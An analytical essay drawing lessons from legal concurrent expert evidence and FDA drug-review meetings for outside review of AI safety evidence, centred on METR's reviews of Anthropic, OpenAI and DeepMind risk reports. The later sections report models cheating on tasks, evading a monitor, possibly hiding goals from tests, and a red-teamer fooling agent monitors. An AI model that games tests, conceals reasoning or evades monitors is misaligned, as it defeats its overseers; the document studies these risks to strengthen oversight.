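Australian judges promoted concurrent evidence largely as a remedy for bias among experts. Freckelton, Reddy and Selby surveyed the country's judges in 1999, and 35% named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence. Another 35% named the way experts presented their evidence or lawyers tested it. A survey of judges' opinions cannot establish how often experts were biased or whether bias led to wrong verdicts.

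The main criticism of the reform, made in Edmond's *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009), is that the case for it rested on the opinions of senior judges who liked it. These judges had designed the procedure, publicised it and praised it in their own judgments. They also benefited most, because it shortened their trials and gave them more control over the evidence. Edmond interviewed more than 50 experts, lawyers, judges and court staff in New South Wales and spent months watching trials. The experts generally liked the joint sessions, but the lawyers on average did not. One expert said costs had seemed to fall for the court but had risen by 150% for the expert's clients.

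Edmond also found published cases in which the procedure had not worked well. One judge wrote that the session had "degenerated" into "an interdisciplinary brawl". In another case, the experts could not agree on what they had said at their private meetings. In a third case, two experts clarified their different diagnoses, but neither changed his mind, and the tribunal still had to choose between them.

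He doubted that seating experts together would remove bias, since lawyers choose experts whose existing views suit the case. Rares himself recounts a nineteenth-century English judge's complaint that, in a case he had worked on as a barrister, the solicitor consulted 68 experts to find one who supported the client. That expert might have been sincere, and a discussion with an opposing expert would not have revealed the other 67. A developer could select a sympathetic evaluator in the same way, so a joint statement about its model should record which other evaluators the developer approached.

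Rares replied that the critics' fears had not come true. He argued that experts value their reputations, and that their joint reports often agree on a point that destroys one side's case, which they would be unlikely to do if they were just serving their clients. This is a better argument than the judges' general satisfaction because it concerns what experts did against their clients' interests. But Rares gave no figure for how often this happened, and he was another judge who favoured the procedure. He accepted Edmond's warning that experts may flatter a judge who asks whether they enjoyed the session, but noted that experts had also praised it to him when he was still a barrister.

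Jackson pointed out that most of the judges and lawyers who were hostile to concurrent evidence had never used it. Using it may have persuaded the others, or they may have tried it because they already liked the idea. The 2016 survey found support beyond the judges, which addresses part of Edmond's criticism, but it has the same self-selection problem.

### When one expert dominates

Critics had warned that the more confident expert might win regardless of the evidence. In 2016, the Civil Justice Council published several accounts of this kind of problem. One expert described the rule of the session as "who dominates wins". Another, who had not been told there would be a joint session, became more talkative as the opposing expert fell silent. A lawyer saw an expert defer to a more senior colleague. Rares wrote in 2017 that he knew of no actual instance, but he admitted that people rarely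 explain in public why they performed badly.

These comments show that domination happens, but the survey did not measure how often it happens or whether it affected any verdicts. A barrister with long experience of arbitration told the Council that an expert who performs badly beside an opponent would probably do badly in cross-examination too. That is plausible, although a barrister can at least protect a shy expert by asking the right questions.

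How judges run the session probably matters as much as the experts' personalities. In the survey, 39% of experts said the judge had not asked them the same questions as their opponent, and 61% said the judge had not alternated who answered first. One expert who spoke first for the claimant could not respond to the two defence experts until he interrupted to ask the judge's permission. The Council recommended equivalent questions, alternating turns and prompt notice to the experts. In an AI review, written answers before the meeting would give further protection, especially if one outside evaluator faces several of the developer's staff.

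### When agreement hides a disagreement

Experts may also agree too readily. Australian rules told them to try to reach agreement, and Edmond suggested that they had their own reasons to agree, since an agreed report spares them cross-examination. Members of a profession might also prefer to settle an awkward question privately. Because the lawyers are absent, nobody can easily find out later why an expert gave way. One expert told Edmond that he or she always offered to write the joint report, and was astonished that opponents accepted, "because you take control of the whole process".

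The Civil Justice Council warned that a joint report may record agreement where the experts do not actually agree. One lawyer had encountered a judge who refused to allow cross-examination on points he thought were agreed. Another thought that joint sessions tended to produce a middle position instead of a win for either expert. As with domination, there are only individual accounts and no count of how often it happens.

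Experts also face pressure not to agree. Edmond argued that lawyers who lose control of the meeting will choose experts who are unlikely to concede anything, and will expect them to stick to their original advice. An unresolved dispute, like an agreement, may therefore not reflect what the experts really think.

A joint statement on AI safety could guard against both problems if it included each expert's original report and explained every change of position. If an evaluator first wrote that a model could probably break into a bank and later agreed that it could not, the decision-maker should be able to see which new fact changed the evaluator's mind. Grading the remaining disagreements by seriousness, as some reviewers of AI evidence do, would also help keep important objections from being left out of a compromise.

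### Did anyone check who was right?

The interim evaluation in Manchester, the 2016 survey and Edmond's interviews all relied on participants' opinions, and none compared the decisions with a known correct answer. Edmond complained in 2009 that there was little evidence about whether outcomes were accurate. He accepted that joint sessions could help judges understand the evidence, which should make some mistakes less likely, but he did not think this guaranteed more accurate decisions.

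One of Edmond's examples shows how a judge could understand every expert and still choose the wrong one. In an Australian medical negligence case, the judge was impressed by a doctor who made reasonable concessions, and noted that two other doctors had not always done so. Edmond objected that a willingness to concede is little indication of whether an opinion rests on reliable facts. Similarly, an evaluator who correctly judges a model to be dangerous and refuses to compromise could seem less reasonable than a developer's expert who concedes several minor points.

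An experiment with a deliberately faulty AI model could test joint statements as well as deadlines. Pairs of experts would write separate reports before meeting, and the researchers would compare both reports and the joint statement with the truth. Suppose 100 pairs begin with one expert right and the other wrong, and 25 of them then agree. The meetings have probably helped if 20 of those pairs agree on the right answer and five on the wrong one, but they have done harm if the numbers are reversed. A survey that counted only agreements would record 25 successes in both cases.

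## Drug approval: what meetings during review changed

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs most of the trials itself and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to allow the sale. Drug approval resembles an AI release more than a lawsuit does, because the decision comes before the product reaches the public and depends mainly on the applicant's own evidence. The FDA added meetings to its reviews on a known date, so analysts could compare review outcomes from before and after the change.

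### Three conversations and two more months

Drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2012 the target was ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, which covers a drug that could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. In October 2012 the FDA began a new review programme for drugs with new active ingredients and for new biological products such as vaccines. It hired a contractor, Eastern Research Group, to study the results, which appear in *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016).

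Under the programme, the company normally meets FDA staff at least two months before it applies, to agree on what a complete application must contain. After the application arrives, the agency has 60 days to check that it is fit for review, and by day 74 it sends a letter listing any problems it has noticed so far. Around the middle of the review, staff telephone the company to describe the significant problems they have found. When most of the specialists have finished their reviews, the two sides hold a late-cycle meeting to discuss the remaining obstacles to approval.

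To allow time for these steps, the FDA started the review clock after the 60-day check instead of on the day the application arrived. Standard reviews therefore took about 12 months in total and priority reviews about eight. Staff also asked more questions between meetings. For new chemical drugs, the average number of information requests rose from 14 per application to 21.

### More approvals in the first round

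Eastern Research Group compared 171 applications that the FDA received and decided between October 2012 and June 2016 with 219 from the previous five fiscal years.

| Outcome | Before the programme | Under the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the first round, all applications | 54.8% | 79.5% |
| Approved in the first round, standard | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Approved in the first round, priority | 71.8% | 90.1% |
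| Median time to first-round approval, standard | 10.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Median time to first-round approval, priority | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
| Approved in any round by June 2016 | 82.6% | 84.2% |

When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can correct them and apply again. Refusals fell from 42% of applications to 17%. But under the old procedure, 61 of the 99 applications that failed in the first round eventually succeeded, so many of the extra first-round approvals were probably drugs that the agency would have approved later anyway.

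Total time to approval is harder to compare. The median for standard drugs, counting every round of review, fell from 13 months to 12, but most of the drugs refused under the programme had not yet entered a second round. Eastern Research Group drew no conclusion from these figures because they were missing the slowest cases.

The reasons for refusal changed too. The table combines the published figures for standard and priority drugs, and a single letter could list several reasons.

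| Problem in the refusal letter | Share of refusals, before | Share of refusals, programme | Share of all applications, before | Share of all applications, programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 68% | 45% | 29% | 8% |
| Efficacy | 50% | 59% | 21% | 10% |
| Product quality | 57% | 52% | 24% | 9% |

Refusals that mentioned safety fell the most. Companies may have used the extra conversations to supply missing data or agree on stronger warnings. Reviewers may also have become more willing to accept risks after months of cooperative discussion. These explanations have opposite implications for accuracy. Telling them apart would require tracking how many of the approved drugs later caused unexpected harm, but the assessment ended at the approval decision.

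### Was it the meetings?

The first-round approval rate was already rising before the programme began, from 40.0% for applications received in fiscal year 2008 to 72.9% for those received in 2012. It was 71.4% in the programme's first year, then 86.0%, then 79.6%. The programme's average is less than seven percentage points above the 2012 rate, a gap that chance could easily produce with only 48 applications in that year.

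The kinds of drug also changed, but this explains less of the difference in approval rates. Priority drugs rose from 36% of applications before the programme to 47% under it. With the earlier mix, the programme's first-round rate would still have been about 77%. Drugs for cancer, genetic disorders and infections, which have high approval rates, grew from 35% of applications to nearly half, and adjusting for that alone also gives about 77%. Neither adjustment accounts for the possibility that companies had become better at running trials.

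*User Fee Extensions Are Key To CDER's First Cycle Review Success*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, argued for another explanation. It said the FDA was extending its deadlines, normally by three months, to consider major new material when it would once have refused the drug. Applications with extensions were approved more often under the programme (90%, up from 60%). But the agency granted extensions slightly less often than before, and the approval rate for applications without one also rose, from 53% to 77%.

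The best evidence that the conversations helped comes from drugs with known problems. FDA staff raised at least one significant issue with the drug in 124 of the mid-cycle calls, and 73% of those drugs were still approved in the first round, compared with 98% of the 46 drugs with no significant issue. Companies evidently resolved many objections before the deadline, although some would have done so under the old procedure too. Several FDA reviewers said their divisions had always told companies about problems as they arose.

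Whether the extra two months saved time overall depends on how much of the rise the programme caused. Before the programme, the median gap between refusal and reapplication for a standard drug was 10.4 months. If the second review took another six, a refusal delayed approval by about 16 months. If the programme caused the full rise of 24.6 percentage points for standard drugs, it saved an average of about four months per application, twice what it added. If it caused only the 5.5-point rise since 2012, it saved less than one month and so caused a net delay. RAND linked shorter deadlines to faster lawsuits, but a longer deadline can also save time if it prevents a second round.

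More recent figures are inconclusive. The programme is still among the FDA's commitments for 2023 to 2027, yet the FDA reported a first-round approval rate of only 52% for standard applications filed in fiscal year 2022. Its preliminary figure for 2024 was 68%. These reports may cover a wider range of drugs than the 2016 assessment, so the lower rates do not show that the meetings stopped working, though they do show that the rate can change considerably under the same procedure.

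The meetings also took up staff time that the FDA had not planned for. Most reviewers found the extra work manageable, but some warned that any further duties could lead to missed deadlines or less thorough reviews. A few wanted to skip the late-cycle meeting when there was nothing serious to discuss. Nine companies declined it, and all nine drugs were approved.

Factory and clinical-site inspections remained a weak point. Inspectors, who mostly worked outside the main review team, finished on schedule for only 46% of applications, and companies often could not find out who was in charge. An AI review could also stall if the outside evaluator reports on time but a separate security team does not.

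### When the agency and its advisers disagree

For some drugs, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to vote in public before it decides. The vote does not bind the agency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a later decision, the FDA went against 36, or 12%. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a similar rate of agreement, with 85% of recommendations matching what the agency did.

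When the FDA departed from a committee's vote, it usually favoured the company. By November 2022 it had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs whose latest vote was negative, and all but five of the 147 whose latest vote was positive. Many of the 20 approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence. One year after the vote, the agency had approved eight of the 66 drugs that a committee had opposed.

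The committees rarely saw the new evidence. The FDA eventually approved 26 drugs that a committee had at some point rejected, but it asked for a second vote on only six of them, and all six of those votes were positive. Advisers had voted to wait for further trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, and the agency approved both before those results were available. An AI developer that fixes a fault after an evaluator objects could avoid this gap by returning the corrected model to the same evaluator.

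High agreement does not prove that the advisers improved the decisions. As Daval and colleagues point out, the FDA may have found the advice persuasive, or the advisers may have predicted what the agency would have done anyway. The agency could also have arranged the meetings to favour the outcome it wanted. It chooses which drugs go to a committee, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

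FDA staff also disagree among themselves. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* counted 155 disputes over drugs from 2011 to 2015. Nearly nine in ten were between different specialties or involved managers. Only 12 were about whether to approve a drug, and in 11 of those the agency approved it but required further study or a plan to manage the risk. Such conditions make sense when the missing evidence can only come from wider use, but they can also let the agency avoid deciding who was right.

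### Appealing a scientific decision

A company that disagrees with a refusal can appeal to the supervisor of the official who made it, and then up the hierarchy as far as the head of the agency. *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden, 2020) explains that the company should first ask the original reviewers to reconsider, and that its appeal must then use only the information they had. Even a new analysis of old data counts as new information. This limits the appeal to whether the reviewers judged the evidence correctly, and sends new evidence back to those reviewers, who know the file best.

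The FDA aims to answer appeals within 30 days, but the count restarts after a meeting with the company or a consultation with experts. Between 2003 and 2014, its main drug centre accepted 140 appeals for review, 81% of those it received. It granted 23 and denied 117. The median response took 30 days when one level of management considered the case and 211 days when two did. Companies took 29 appeals to a higher level, where officials completely overturned the earlier decision only once.

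These figures may make the process look less useful than it is. *Formal Dispute Resolution* (Torrente and Kaur, 2018) describes a case in which the company and the reviewers disagreed about how to handle missing data. The senior office denied the appeal but proposed a third statistical method, which gave a statistically significant result, and the FDA approved the drug without another trial. Torrente and Kaur calculated that seven of the nine products they had recently helped with gained an easier path to approval, although the FDA would count nine of the twelve appeals involved as failures. They are lawyers who represent applicants and turn down appeals they expect to lose, so their success rate is probably well above average.

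The FDA also ordinarily hears appeals only from the applicant, partly because outsiders seldom have the information to support an appeal. Appeals can therefore correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval. An AI procedure with the same rule would help developers but leave outside evaluators with no way to challenge a release.

Allowing new evidence on appeal creates a different problem, because it makes a reversal harder to interpret. The FDA has a separate outside panel for scientific disputes over medical devices. *Left to Their Own Devices* reports that it had met only three times. Its first case was Intergel, a solution intended to reduce scarring after gynaecological surgery. An advisory committee had voted against it because of a higher infection rate and doubtful benefit. The panel considered a narrower proposed use and an additional animal study, and voted in favour. Since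 the proposed use and the evidence had both changed, the second vote does not show that the first was wrong.

### What carries over to an AI release

The meeting before submission would be the easiest part to copy. A developer and an evaluator could agree on the tests, the access and the format of the records while the model was still in training, so the meeting need not delay the release. The mid-cycle call would also be useful if it came early enough for the developer to respond.

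An AI review would be much shorter, however. A new drug goes through years of trials and then most of a year of review, while the June 2026 executive order described by Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, asks developers for up to 30 days. The FDA's two extra months lengthened a standard review by a fifth, and a fifth of a 30-day review is six days. A call on day 15 would leave two weeks to answer an objection, which is too little time for the most thorough tests. A refused drug can return ten months later and still be valuable, but an AI model would by then face much newer competitors.

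Drug reviewers also have more settled standards of proof. They can still argue about missing data, as in Torrente and Kaur's example, but both sides know roughly what a convincing trial looks like before it starts. AI evaluators often dispute whether the test measured the right thing. Repeating a drug trial is also more informative than repeating a test on a model with evaluation awareness, which a drug cannot have. Official expectations for AI can be hard to find out too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had not published the voluntary testing framework it finished in August.

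The largest difference between drug review and AI model review is that the FDA can refuse approval. A drug company answers the FDA's questions because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. The 2026 order gives the government no authority to block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), so a developer can leave an objection unanswered and release on schedule. The rise in first-round drug approvals, whatever its cause, took place among companies that had to satisfy the reviewer, so it is weak evidence about what the same meetings would do in a voluntary system.

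In 2026, the idea of copying drug approval came up in American politics mainly as something to reject. According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), the outgoing adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration would not require formal licensing. A search in December 2026 found no detailed proposal from that year to apply the FDA's procedure to AI models. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith", which does not depend on a licensing agency. The administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the plan had lost momentum. Such a body could agree on common tests, but it could stop a release only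 if its members or the law gave it that power.

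## Records of outside reviews of AI developers' safety evidence

A few AI developers have let outsiders question their safety evidence, although the outsiders could not stop a release. Most of the detailed records come from the non-profit evaluator METR. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR lists its objections and grades how serious they are. The lists show which disagreements a few weeks of questions can settle.

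### Four weeks of questions about Claude Opus 4.6

Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as doing deliberately poor safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument for that conclusion and gives the date of each step in the review.

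| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Anthropic sends METR a draft of the risk report | 0 |
| 25 February | METR returns a draft of its review | 14 |
| 3 March | Anthropic sends a revised risk report | 20 |
| 4 March | METR submits two versions of its review for Anthropic's approval | 21 |
| 12 March | METR publishes both versions | 29 |

A small METR team discussed the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds. Anthropic also gave METR a draft critique by one of its internal teams and the five passages it planned to redact from the public version. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, although it believed Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

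The whole process would barely fit into the 30 days requested of developers in the June 2026 executive order. The last eight days were for approving and publishing METR's text, steps that could wait until later in a private review before a release.

METR graded each objection by its effect on Anthropic's main conclusion. The table counts the objections in both versions of the review.

| Grade | Meaning | Draft of 11 February | Revision of 3 March |
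|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion | 0 | 0 |
| Significant | Creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the main conclusion | 8 | 6 |
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion | 15 | 9 |
| Resolved by private correspondence | METR withdrew the objection after receiving information that is not in the risk report | 3 | 2 |

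The revision removed two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR pointed out that other stages could produce them too. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to create such goals.

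The two sides reached less agreement than the counts suggest. Two of the minor objections were that Anthropic had not explained the reasoning behind a sentence, and a developer can satisfy such an objection by deleting the sentence. The other significant objection that METR removed from the list was that Anthropic should say which abilities sabotage requires, ideally in a form that a test could refute. METR still complained in the revised summary about a lack of falsifiable predictions.

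Some of the most useful information came out only in the correspondence. Anthropic had reported that the model refused fewer safety research tasks than its predecessors, and METR wanted to know why. After Anthropic explained the cause privately, METR withdrew its objection. Anthropic also said its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

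Private answers like these help the reviewer more than the public, who have to trust METR's judgement that an answer was good enough. The list also differs from a joint expert statement because only METR wrote it. Readers can see which objections remained after the revision, but they don't learn why Anthropic kept its position on them.

### "0 of 16"

Anthropic based its argument that the model had limited abilities mainly on a survey of its own staff. According to the risk report, 0 of 16 participants believed that better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic's system card, a longer technical document about the model, three participants had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

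METR objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result. Both sets of numbers came from Anthropic, so the two sides did not disagree about what had happened. If the risk report had included the first answers beside the final ones, there would have been no dispute over what was observed.

A dispute over validity would have remained. The five employees may have misunderstood the question and corrected themselves once somebody explained it, or they may have felt pressure to give their employer a more convenient answer. METR said it needed a better description of the follow-up to tell how much pressure had affected the answers.

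Even a polite follow-up can distort a survey if it goes only to people who gave one of the answers. Suppose three of the eleven people who said no had also misread the question and would have said yes after a conversation. If nobody follows up with them, only mistakes in the other direction get corrected.

METR could probably have settled this quickly with Anthropic's records. It would have needed the original questions and answers, the messages to the five participants, and the senders' names or job titles. It would also have needed to know whether the other eleven got the same messages. If the records were incomplete, an outsider could have surveyed all 16 again, anonymously, within a few days.

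Even a perfectly conducted survey would have left a dispute over what could be inferred from it. If 17% of a company's staff hold an opinion, a random sample of 16 has about a 5% chance of including none of them. Employees may also all be wrong about what a new model can do. METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability, and recommended tests that could rule one out.

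METR graded the wording of "0 of 16" as a minor issue, but one of its two major disagreements was over the lack of good evidence about the model's limits, including the reliance on this survey. A reader who saw only the grades would not know that this disagreement was connected to the minor issue.

Another Anthropic document, the company-wide risk report of February 2026, also had a problem with a survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. The dispute was only about what was observed, so anyone with the raw answers could settle it.

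### Objections that needed new experiments

METR's other major disagreement was about the tests for dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios, including some that tempted the model to overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself. METR expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model did so and whether it then behaved differently.

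METR had its own reasons to suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed something. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model, Opus 4.5, in five. METR warned that it had used different software for the two models and had not checked them for cheating in exactly the same way. Cheating on a programming task is also much less serious than sabotage. But if Anthropic's tests had missed this kind of bad behaviour, they might have missed other kinds too.

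The dispute about the model's limits also involved elicitation. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was bad at reasoning without revealing its thoughts, but Anthropic had not trained the model to be as good at this as it could be. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 sometimes evaded a monitor when the model's written reasoning was turned off. METR had not yet run the same test on Opus 4.6.

Exchanging messages could not resolve disputes like these, because neither side had the necessary results. METR rated its view "uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, both before and after Anthropic revised its report. Anthropic sent the revision six days after METR's draft, which is long enough to rewrite an argument but probably not to design, run and check a new experiment. A reviewer that wants new experiments needs to ask for them at the start.

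A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. This suggests that current models would struggle to exploit the weakness, because they usually need to write out their plans.

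In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Such tests do not have to delay a release, because the monitoring software usually exists before the new model is finished.

### What an answer is worth

The clearest factual correction comes from an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the report under review, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations. It assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use.

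Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that had to be true for METR's conclusions to hold. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, and that METR was seeing the model's full written reasoning and not a summary. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why.

METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees knew. It asked Anthropic to let its own staff read the answers, and got permission to interview employees who had not yet read them. METR managed to interview only one employee, a volunteer, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One volunteer is a very weak check on a large company, but the method takes little effort and would be easy to extend.

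METR asked Anthropic how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. A model that is punished in training for writing about bad behaviour may learn to leave those thoughts out and behave badly anyway, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

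The checklist gave METR a specific answer to follow up on, much like the clue that helped the honest party in the experiments by Block and colleagues, although Anthropic seems to have been mistaken rather than deceptive. But METR still depended on Anthropic to look for the evidence and report it, and a dishonest developer could have repeated its first answer instead.

Ten weeks of discussion reduced the 2025 pilot review's list of open objections from 23 (17 minor and six significant) to 12 (nine minor and three significant). Three weeks of discussion reduced the 2026 list from 23 to 15. These figures do not establish that longer reviews have sharply diminishing returns, because the models and arguments differed, METR decides what counts as a single objection, and some objections in the final 2025 list were new.

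*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes what happens when reviewers can ask almost nothing. Its six reviewers put in about four person-months but had little contact with DeepMind, and many of their questions stayed open:

- Did "the model" mean only Gemini 2.5 Pro, or also the tools, memory and safety filters around it?
- Which teams would use it inside the company, and who would oversee them?
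- Did "internal deployment" include the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees?
- Did the safety case cover a person deliberately misusing a model that was also scheming?
- Why did DeepMind consider the weaknesses it had admitted acceptable?

DeepMind staff could probably have answered several of these questions in one meeting, and the answers would have affected the substance of the review. The reviewers judged that the risk needed very rigorous evidence, partly because the model might be used throughout Google, including in Search and Android. A lower standard might have been appropriate if only a few closely supervised researchers had access.

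The reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence with confirmation theory, which compares how likely a result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that a model without it fails the test 95% of the time. A failed test raises the reviewer's confidence only to 91% if, as the critic thinks, a model with the ability would hide it and fail 80% of the time. Confidence rises to 99% if such a model would fail just 10% of the time, as the developer thinks.

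People who use this calculation end up arguing about the second probability, which nobody knows. Barrett and colleagues published no such figures because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who did the exercise valued it as a way of looking at the evidence from different angles. The team described the outputs as "not directly useful" but still thought the exercise worth attempting if time permits. In a review lasting a few weeks, the time would probably be better spent getting answers from the developer.

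### Before the release or after it

METR finished its review of Opus 4.6 after the public had been using the model for weeks. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks, which had passed without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. No reviewer can have this evidence before a release. Public use would also soon expose a model that constantly broke things, but a weakness that a model had hidden in some code might go unnoticed for years.

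The review of automated research depended even more on what happened after release. It assessed whether Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion that this risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. By May 2026 it agreed, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

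In both cases, METR agreed with the main conclusion but judged the evidence Anthropic had first presented less favourably. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that earlier judgement, which they would miss if they saw only that METR agreed. METR seems to have recognised the difference, since each time it published reviews of both the original and revised texts and advised readers to rely on the review of the original.

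Anthropic's next risk report also received outside review, but only after publication. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, gives the report's publication date as 14 August. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report described the situation as of 15 July, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, had not used its power to request an outside review.

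METR published its review of the August risk report's section on misalignment on 20 October, 67 days after the report, and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after the report. Between the report and these reviews, METR published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR ran those tests before the model's release, so outsiders can work to a developer's schedule, although testing a model is a different task from checking the developer's whole argument about risk.

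A review that comes too late to inform the release decision can still improve the next risk report, and it may affect how the company uses the model internally.

OpenAI's review of its gpt-oss testing is the main exception, because outsiders examined the method before the release. OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could download the model and retrain it. To estimate the worst an attacker could do, its researchers trained the model to answer harmful requests and to get better at biology and hacking, then tested whether it reached the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High".

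Repeating this work would have been expensive, so OpenAI instead asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods and results. They received a draft paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, and had a one-hour session with the paper's authors. According to METR (2025), the reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days.

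The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI reported in the model card that it had acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones, and it published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. The table lists three recommendations that it accepted and the three that it rejected.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Train the model on tasks more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Accepted |
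| Separate cases where the model refused from cases where it lacked the ability | Accepted |
| State what computing power, skill and data the imagined attacker has | Accepted |
| In all tests, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | Rejected, because OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is dangerous | Rejected, because no other test measured the same thing |
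| Measure what the open model adds where closed models refuse to help | Rejected, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in testing |

ProtocolQA could have decided how OpenAI classified the model. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR asked for extra checks on this test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

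METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of them, but METR counted eight as implemented and one as only partly addressed. The disputed recommendation asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", and METR thought OpenAI had merely described a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance, but did not say what they were.

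The outside reviewers could therefore improve the tests but could not check the conclusion drawn from them, because a reviewer who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether a score was close to it. OpenAI's own safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached "High", and the company released it. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", which caused a similar problem. Both developers could have prevented this by writing down a standard before the tests.

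### Who decides what the public sees

Confidentiality agreements gave developers varying amounts of control over what METR could publish.

| Review | Developer's control over publication | Changes METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic checked the text, on the informal understanding that it was looking for confidential information | None |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft |
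| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic could redact passages or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor objection |
| Four companies together | None could block the public report, but each could withdraw earlier or redact its own information | Redactions and minor edits |

METR said that none of the changes to the single-company reviews altered its conclusions. The gpt-oss edit is still awkward because it affected the point on which METR and OpenAI disagreed. In discussing OpenAI's criteria for "High", METR originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. Readers know that METR's review was changed but can't judge how much the differences between the draft and the paper mattered.

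A veto can distort the record even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid one. METR described the veto over the Opus 4.6 review as part of a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders would have known that something was missing if Anthropic had blocked publication.

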